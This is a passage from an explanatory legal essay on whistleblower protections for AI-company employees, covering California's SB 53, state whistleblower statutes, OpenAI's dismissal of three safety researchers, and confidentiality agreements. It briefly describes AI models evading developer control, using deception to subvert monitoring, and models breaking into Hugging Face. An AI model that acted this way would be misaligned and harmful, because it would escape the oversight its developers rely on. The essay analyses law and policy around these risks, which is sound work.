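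The usual reply is that the employee's belief must be reasonable. Under the federal test, a neutral observer with the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out must be able to conclude that her information showed a danger. Expertise can help her, as it helped Chambers, who knew both police work and the roads her officers patrolled. Ganz and Koch would compare an AI worker with a reasonable person of similar expertise.

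A 2012 amendment wrote the distinction between policy disputes and reports of danger into the federal act, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI employee who complained about the size of the safety budget would resemble Chambers when she mentioned the $8 million. If the employee instead reported that understaffing had led the company to release a particular model without finishing its biological-weapons tests, the report would be closer to Chambers's description of the accidents on the parkway.

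The reply is a less complete answer to the objection about speculation, because AI experts disagree so widely about the risks. The test is only whether an observer *could* reasonably see a danger, so an employer can't win just by finding an expert who disagrees. But the danger must also be specific, which should exclude most warnings based on general forecasts. The objection is strongest in Illinois, where a sincere belief might be enough even if it is unreasonable.

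For AI workers, the greater problem may be that the standard protects too little. Courts developed it in cases about car accidents, toxic dust and land mines, where people already understood how the harm would happen. A new kind of AI catastrophe would have no precedent, and by the time an employee could show that it was likely and near, there might be little time left to prevent it. Bullock and Arnold accept that the danger standard in the federal AI bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Legislators could protect earlier warnings by requiring less evidence of likelihood and timing, but this would also protect more false alarms.

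## State laws written for frontier AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, partly fills the gap in section 1102.5 for companies that train the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of the act requires developers to publish how they manage extreme risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

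### Which companies it binds

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers." The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

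Once a company has crossed the computing threshold, its employees can report dangers from its smaller models too. This is because the whistleblower part of the act defines catastrophic risk using the term "foundation model," which has no minimum size and is broader than the "frontier model" used in the main part. A start-up that has never crossed the threshold is outside the act, however dangerous its models are. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), industry groups made a similar point when they objected to the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build risky models. The state's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

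### What an employee can report

The act protects reports that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the developer has violated the act's other rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

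- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The provision does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, so an engineer could not use it to warn about a lawful military use of her company's model. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful federal activity can still kill people, as atomic bomb tests in Nevada did.

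The threshold excludes some serious warnings. The engineer who found that hostile emails could make a hospital's AI agent change a patient's dose had a strong claim under New York's danger standard, but under SB 53 she would have to show that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The safety researcher's model fits the third item on the list because it evades oversight, but she would also need evidence that it could cause that much harm.

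The act's rules for developers give employees more to report. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

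A large developer can therefore now break the law by breaking a promise in its own framework. For example, if the framework requires it to finish biological-weapons tests before releasing any model, and it releases one without finishing them, an employee can cite SB 53. Before 2026, she might have struggled to name a law that this broke. But SB 53 also lets the company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and gives it some incentive to promise less in the first place.

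### Which employees it protects

Commentators disagree about which employees the act protects. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, write that all employees can report violations, but only those whose jobs cover critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk. Luskin reads the act as protecting only the second group.

Luskin is right that SB 53's own protection is limited, for both kinds of report, to "covered employees," meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." But the act also preserves other employees' right to report violations of it under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Ganz and Koch are therefore right about the result, although most employees get their protection from the older law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB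 53* likewise describes the new provisions as an extension of the existing ones.

Any of a developer's employees can report to the state that it lied about a dangerous test result, but only a covered employee can report the danger if the developer publishes the result honestly and releases the model anyway.

The definition of a covered employee depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The whistleblower part lists four kinds:

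- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or property damage (the weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

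The last item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The act uses these incidents to describe the jobs it covers, so someone whose job is to prevent them is covered before any has happened. Luskin objects that employees shouldn't have to wait for such dramatic events, but the act doesn't require them to.

### Four workers

| Worker | Can she report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? | Can she report a violation of SB 53? |
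|---|---|---|
| Red-team tester employed by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Product engineer who stumbles on a test result | Probably not | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Only if the law treats her as a covered employee | Only if the law treats her as an employee |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Perhaps, but with protection only from her own employer |

A red-team tester attacks a model to find how it could fail or be misused. If she checks whether it helps people make nerve gas, she is assessing the risk of a critical safety incident. A tester who only checks whether it tells offensive jokes might not qualify. The safety researcher almost certainly qualifies, because she tests whether a model evades oversight.

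The product engineer designs the company's chat app and happens to see the nerve-gas results in a shared folder. She has the same evidence as the tester, but assessing it isn't her job. She might become a covered employee if her manager asked her to build a filter against nerve-gas requests, since she would then be helping to address the risk. The act doesn't specify how much of a person's job must involve such work.

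Whether the act covers the contractor depends on her working arrangements. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that it covers some contractors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. State law often presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that her work is outside its usual business. A developer would find that hard to prove about someone who tests its models full-time, but a consultant with her own firm and several clients would have a much weaker claim to employee status.

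Someone who works for an outside evaluator is not the developer's employee. Section 1102.5 may stop the evaluator from firing her for reporting the developer's violation to a government agency, but it would not stop the developer from ending its contract with the evaluator.

The July 2025 version of the bill was broader. It would have protected contractors and all of a developer's employees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would also have forbidden developers to stop organizations that help them assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those organizations' staff, from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about such a risk. This provision did not mention retaliation, so a developer might still have been free to drop an evaluator that spoke up.

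Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details behind the late amendments. Letters in the legislature's files showed that opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final act.

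### Whom a covered employee can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to any of these recipients:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her at work;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Luskin considers it unclear whether the act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. The text strongly suggests California's, because it lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline and requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature each year on what those employees disclose. The US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

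The act doesn't define "federal authority," so it is less clear whether the term covers a US senator. The safety researcher could point out that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally, and that its stated aims include alerting policymakers to serious risks. Her employer would reply that a single senator usually has no power to investigate the company or order it to do anything, and that laws meant to protect reports to members of Congress often mention members explicitly, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. A committee with subpoena power looks more like an authority than one of its members does. Until a court decides, she would be taking a risk by writing only to her senator.

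SB 53 doesn't protect reports made directly to state legislators, because they are neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. The Attorney General may, however, forward covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

An employee could easily make the mistake of reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts incident reports from developers and the public but isn't on the list of recipients. Section 1102.5 would protect her for telling the office about a violation, but she might have no protection for telling it only about a danger. Reporting to a human-resources investigator inside the company could be a similar mistake, because an investigator with no responsibility for critical safety incidents may not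 be a covered employee.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report these concerns internally and anonymously. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and their response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. If her belief was sincere but unreasonable, she would have to rely on her anonymity, which may not last long if only three people ran the test she describes.

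### Criticism from both sides

Critics such as Luskin argue that the act protects too few people and sets the threshold for harm too high. She expects companies to exploit its qualifications in court, which would make cases long and expensive. Ganz and Koch argue more broadly that the act leaves too much to individual employees. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but in Ganz and Koch's reading they don't have to report the specifics of a risk or act on it before harm occurs. An employee may therefore have to risk her career to give the state information that the company could have provided.

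The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told legislators that the whistleblower provisions were unnecessary because existing law already covered AI workers and gave employers a clear rule by protecting reports of illegal acts. They called the danger standard "inherently subjective," since researchers often disagree about what is risky. *More on SB 53*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, warned of "serious side-effects" and likewise noted that California already protected whistleblowers.

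The groups overstated what existing law covers. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud or violations of securities rules, but the groups wrote that it protects those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The state workplace-safety law they cited covers unsafe working conditions. Neither law would protect a tester who reports that a model can design a biological weapon, if her company has been honest about that capability.

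Their point about subjectivity is stronger, but SB 53's high threshold partly addresses it. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger that could kill dozens of people or cause enormous damage. A complaint that her company releases models too quickly isn't enough alone. The restriction to certain staff is harder to defend. It may keep out some uninformed complaints, but the reasonable cause requirement already does that. The restriction also excludes the product engineer even when her evidence is as good as the tester's.

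Supporters of the act emphasize that it requires little of companies. Anthropic told legislators that the act would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Bullock and Arnold described whistleblower protections in general as "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions." According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, SB 53 also won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The act adds to employees' existing rights without replacing them, so even a weak protection leaves no employee worse off.

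A report is of little use if the office receiving it can't understand it. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier AI employees in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. After SB 53 passed, the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Both states already had general whistleblower laws broader than California's, so their AI workers depend less on an AI-specific clause.

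New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It appears to have no whistleblower clause, so employees would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Section 740 protects most of them better than SB 53 would, because it isn't limited to certain staff and doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The product engineer with the nerve-gas results would have a good claim in New York, although she would normally have to tell a supervisor before going to the government.

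The RAISE Act will still help whistleblowers because it gives developers new legal duties. An employee who believes her company has broken one can report a violation under section 740 without having to prove a substantial and specific danger.

A comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a schedule that is probably for the Illinois law. Under that schedule, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow a year later. Whatever the law adds for whistleblowers, employees in Illinois can already report dangers under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Once the new requirements are in force, employees should be able to report violations of those too.

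Which of these laws an employee can use may depend on where she works. SB 53 doesn't specify whether it protects a California company's staff in other states, and courts generally presume that California statutes don't apply to events outside the state. A tester at a San Francisco developer's New York office would be wise to follow section 740's rules as well as SB 53's.

### Proposed changes and known use

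On August 21, 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had lobbied against the bill in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The break-in did not trigger the act's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these.

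OpenAI wanted the act to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal would have helped whistleblowers indirectly, though it left the whistleblower provisions unchanged. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. If the act had required monitoring, employees in their position could have reported its absence to the state as a violation, without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

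The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, apparently without an amendment to SB 53. California did enact two AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which establish a state-recognized system for independent assessments, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If these laws lead developers to use more outside auditors, more people will know about dangerous models without being able to use SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

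No employee is publicly known to have used those provisions. Devin Kim's case against xAI doesn't test them, because he alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before the provisions took effect. The best-known accusation under the act came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).

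The act exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law, so employees may have made some that the public doesn't know about. The Attorney General must publish annual summaries of the reports starting in 2027, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

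## Telling outside safety groups, the press or colleagues instead

SB 53 doesn't protect a report to an outside safety group, a journalist or a colleague with no authority over the problem, and few other whistleblower statutes do. This gap became important around October 1, 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating whether they had leaked information to an outside researcher.

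### Taking a warning to the press

Federal employees can sometimes tell the press about a danger and keep their legal protection. In July 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, attended a briefing about a possible hijacking plot. Soon afterwards the Transportation Security Administration canceled marshals' overnight missions from Las Vegas, and a supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the decision was dangerous and illegal, so he told an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision. It fired him in 2006, after learning he was the source, because its regulations forbade him to reveal sensitive security information.

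In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that these regulations did not remove his protection. The Court concluded that Congress meant something narrower by "law" alone, because it had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the Whistleblower Protection Act. The government warned that a ruling for MacLean would let individual employees endanger the public by revealing security secrets, but the Court answered that Congress or the president could deal with that problem. A tester at a civilian agency could rely on this case if she told a reporter that her superiors had ignored a dangerous model, as long as she left out companies' trade secrets.

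Private employees usually lose their protection if they go to a reporter. Boeing fired two auditors who told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because it covers reports to Congress, and a newspaper article could bring the information to Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected this argument because Congress had listed who could receive protected reports and left out the media.

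There are a few exceptions. The law on asbestos in schools protects disclosures to anyone, and in 1982 a federal court in Kansas held that workplace-safety law protected an employee who talked to a newspaper about conditions at a construction site. Neither would protect someone who tells a reporter that a model can design a biological weapon. If any sources for Axios's November article on unreleased models were current employees, they probably had to rely on anonymity.

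### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment and had contributed to a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. Most of what follows comes from a *Wall Street Journal* account that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

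- **July and August:** After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR investigate, with Korbak as its technical contact. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see.
- **September 1:** The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.
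- **Later in September:** OpenAI investigated the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt.
- **Around October 1:** About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.
- **October 8:** By this date the researchers had published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
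- **October 9:** OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals.

In its October 9 statement, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but it did not identify the breach. It denied that it had fired them for raising concerns or speaking out. The company also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that using Signal was not the sole reason for the firings.

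The researchers say that they never shared confidential information outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He also says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the version he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

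Wang's case is different because it concerns an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself. The reason for Wang's dismissal is therefore unclear, since she says the access was the only reason she heard.

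In their letter, they asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to embed outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set clear rules for employees who work with outside groups. They did not ask to be rehired. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, can publish information based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

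"Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Casar said on the day the *Journal* broke the story, according to Common Dreams. On October 29, he and 19 other House Democrats asked in a letter what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers wanted answers by November 13, Constantin reported, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

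Many outsiders side with the researchers. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to OpenAI's record, including the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher who says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. These cases are a reason to investigate, but they don't show what happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't easily publish without revealing the information it wants to protect.

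### Would a whistleblower statute protect them?

None of the three appears to have filed a legal claim, and no agency has announced an investigation. If they sued, they could argue that OpenAI punished them either for talking to outsiders or for raising concerns inside the company. The second argument is much stronger, because the law rarely protects disclosures to an outside evaluator.

None of SB 53, section 1102.5, New York's section 740 or the federal contractor statutes names private evaluators as protected recipients of reports. The Illinois Whistleblower Act comes closest. It protects a disclosure to a supervisor in an organization that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor informs the employer. An Illinois engineer who reported a danger to the head of an evaluation team working for her company might be protected. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a person "working for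 the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A listed company's outside evaluator might fit that description, but the report would have to concern fraud or a securities violation.

Neither law is likely to help the three researchers, since OpenAI is a private company based in California. They might have been safer giving the same warning to AI testers at a federal agency, because SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority." But they would still have needed evidence of a violation or a catastrophic danger.

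Their internal reports fit SB 53 better. All three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to understand or control. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and had posted a similar proposal by Greenblatt in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Most of the two dozen people in that channel were ordinary colleagues, but Pachocki probably counts as someone with authority over Balesni. The three also appear to be covered employees, because Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor models and Wang helped lead the program that produced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe to use.

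The content of those reports is a bigger obstacle to protection. A proposal that companies avoid a certain design may be a policy recommendation rather than a report of a specific danger. Korbak's complaint that METR would get too little access is also weak, because no law seems to have required OpenAI to give METR any access. The researchers would need a more concrete report, such as a warning that a particular OpenAI model could escape monitoring and cause a catastrophe, or that the company was breaking its own published safety framework. They might have written such messages, but none is public.

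They would then have to show that these warnings contributed to their dismissal. The timing and their accounts of what OpenAI told them help their case. OpenAI would reply that it fired them for mishandling information, and its strongest evidence would be records of a serious breach. A sincere earlier warning would not excuse such a breach. But a jury might suspect a pretext if the records showed only authorized conversations on an unapproved app.

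Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI raises a similar question about internal warnings. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, he alleges that the company fired him days before he was due to present safety recommendations to its leaders. The OpenAI researchers could also bring a public-policy claim. Gantt suggests in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that such a claim might succeed for an employee fired after disclosing a serious AI risk. The researchers could cite SB 53 as the source of the policy, but a judge might ask why the legislature left evaluators off the list of recipients if it wanted to protect conversations with them.

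### When raising concerns is the job

Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). That may help him show that he had permission, but it could also count against him, because some courts give less protection to "duty speech", meaning disclosures that workers make as part of their ordinary duties.

Under the False Claims Act, several courts have required compliance staff to make clear that they were going beyond their usual work. The courts reason that an employer pays an auditor to find problems, so a report from her is not a sign of conflict. Without some extra requirement, almost any auditor who was fired could claim it was retaliation for her latest report. The obvious objection is that this rule gives the least protection to the people most likely to find serious wrongdoing.

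Most of the statutes that matter for AI workers avoid this problem. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 has no similar provision, but it protects only people responsible for dealing with certain risks, so excluding what they say while doing that work would make little sense. In 2010, the Labor Department's review board rejected an exception to Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reports made as part of an employee's job.

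Even so, a safety tester may have trouble proving that she was fired for her reports. If she reports 40 failed tests and her managers thank her for each one, they can plausibly deny that the 41st led them to fire her. Her claim would be stronger if she had refused to soften a report, or had taken one to a senior executive after her manager ignored it.

The rule is harsher for federal employees whose job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. They must prove "actual retaliation," according to *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*, from Chuck Grassley's office, while most federal whistleblowers have to show only that a disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's decision. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, says there that a recent Merit Systems Protection Board decision extended the heavier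 burden to anyone whose job description allows them to act on problems they discover. If he is right, that burden could apply to many government AI testers.

Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in March 2026 that would let these employees use the contributing-factor test. The bill would help a tester at a federal agency but would not change the law for someone like Korbak at a private company.

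### Staff who act together

The National Labor Relations Act protects private employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection," even if they have no union. It can cover conversations with colleagues and joint appeals to the press, which most whistleblower statutes don't cover. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore.

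AI workers have begun to organize. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, staff at several companies used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, according to a *New York Times* report in The Irish Times. Some joined the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments." In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading companies, Wang among them, had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. The researchers' letter counts 394 signatories at OpenAI alone.

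The petition was clearly a group action, but the act also requires a connection to the signatories' interests as employees. That connection can be fairly loose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the act covered a newsletter that urged workers to oppose a state anti-union law and criticized a president's veto of a higher minimum wage. But the Court also said some appeals would be too remote from workers' interests to qualify.

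A petition to save the public from AI may well be too remote from the signatories' working conditions to be protected. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found that they were worried about the patients and not about their own working conditions. AI staff could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but they would face that danger as members of the public. They would have a better claim if they jointly demanded protection from retaliation or more staff for safety testing. A petition against building AI systems that would replace the signatories might also be protected.

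The act also excludes supervisors, and managers who help to set company policy. OpenAI might argue that this excluded Korbak, who helped to write its safety strategy, or Wang, who helped to lead a program. Employees can also lose protection if they attack the company's product without linking the criticism to a labor dispute, as television technicians did in a 1953 Supreme Court case. Employees cannot sue under the act. They must instead file a charge with the board within six months, and the board's general counsel decides whether to pursue it. For the OpenAI researchers, the deadline is about the end of March 2027.

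California's labor code may protect a petition to the government better. It forbids employers to control their employees' political activities by threatening to fire them. The state's supreme court said in 1979 that these activities include supporting a cause as well as a candidate, so Wang's signature would probably count. But she would have to show that OpenAI fired her for signing. That could be hard, because hundreds of her colleagues signed the same petition and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later endorsed the idea of slowing the most advanced AI research.

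## What confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can forbid

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 probably still have to keep its secrets. An AI company can sue a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, and most whistleblower statutes give only limited help against such a suit.

### Three promises

Technology workers often make three promises when they join or leave a company. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids them to share non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and relies only on public facts. An arbitration agreement sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually in closed hearings and with little right of appeal.

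| Promise | Can it stop a report of securities fraud to the SEC? | Can it stop a voluntary letter to a senator? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No | Unclear, unless a statute protects the letter |
| Non-disparagement | No | Unclear, unless a statute protects the letter |
| Arbitration | No | No, but an arbitrator may decide whether the letter broke another promise |

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that harms the public interest. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from talking to the agency that investigates job discrimination. A judge might apply the same reasoning to an agreement that keeps employees from talking to Congress. But a former employee would find out only after the company had sued her. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a suit can discourage people even if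 the suit would fail.

Some statutes limit these agreements directly. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports the act protects. California's section 1102.5 forbids policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government, but it has an exception for trade secrets. Companies with federal contracts generally can't use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from telling federal investigators about fraud or waste on a contract. None of these rules clearly covers a voluntary conversation with a senator about a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law.

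### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to reveal that it existed or to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, they risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. AIWI reports that such terms seem to have been common since 2017, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

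The public learned of the agreements because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign one when he left in 2024. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

On May 18, 2024, the day after Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements, Sam Altman said that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologized and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed it to do so, although Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticize the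 employee. Anthropic also removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. Five senators wrote to Altman that month to ask for changes. AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC on the complaint. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing them, so the lack of public action doesn't mean it found nothing wrong.

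OpenAI's reversal was voluntary. Bullock and Arnold note that it did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose these terms, so another AI company could propose them now. A pending federal bill would prevent contracts from waiving the rights it gives AI whistleblowers.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule bans impeding people from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

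A company can break the SEC's rule without silencing anybody. In the first case brought under it, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing the interviews without its lawyers' permission. The SEC had no evidence that the warning had stopped anyone from coming forward.

Two cases from September 2023 are closer to the OpenAI complaint:

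- Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid $225,000. Its separation agreements let former employees contact the government but made them give up any whistleblower reward.
- The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. It had forbidden employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC, and had made some departing employees confirm that they had filed no complaints with the government before it paid them deferred compensation.

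In January 2025, Two Sigma, also an investment firm, paid $90 million in another large SEC case, mainly for failing to fix known weaknesses in its trading models, but also for making departing employees state that they had filed no complaints with any agency. The SEC changed leadership a few days later and doesn't appear to have brought a prominent case under the rule since. A company drafting agreements may therefore see less risk than it did in 2023, particularly because employees probably can't sue under the rule themselves.

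The rule doesn't cover reports to Congress because it protects only communication with SEC staff. A company could comply by adding a sentence to its NDA that allows employees to contact the SEC, while still forbidding them to give the same information to a senator. The rule also doesn't help someone who wants to tell the SEC about a danger that her company has honestly disclosed.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the Senate

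Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta shows how a private agreement can interfere with talking to Congress. She was director of global public policy at Meta, then called Facebook, until the company fired her in August 2017. She says she was gathering evidence of sexual harassment by her supervisor when she was fired. Meta says it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that its investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

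Two weeks later, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause. Meta stresses that she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Wynn-Williams says in her *Complaint* (2026) that she had no real choice, because she had to sign to keep her family's health coverage and to claim more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself.

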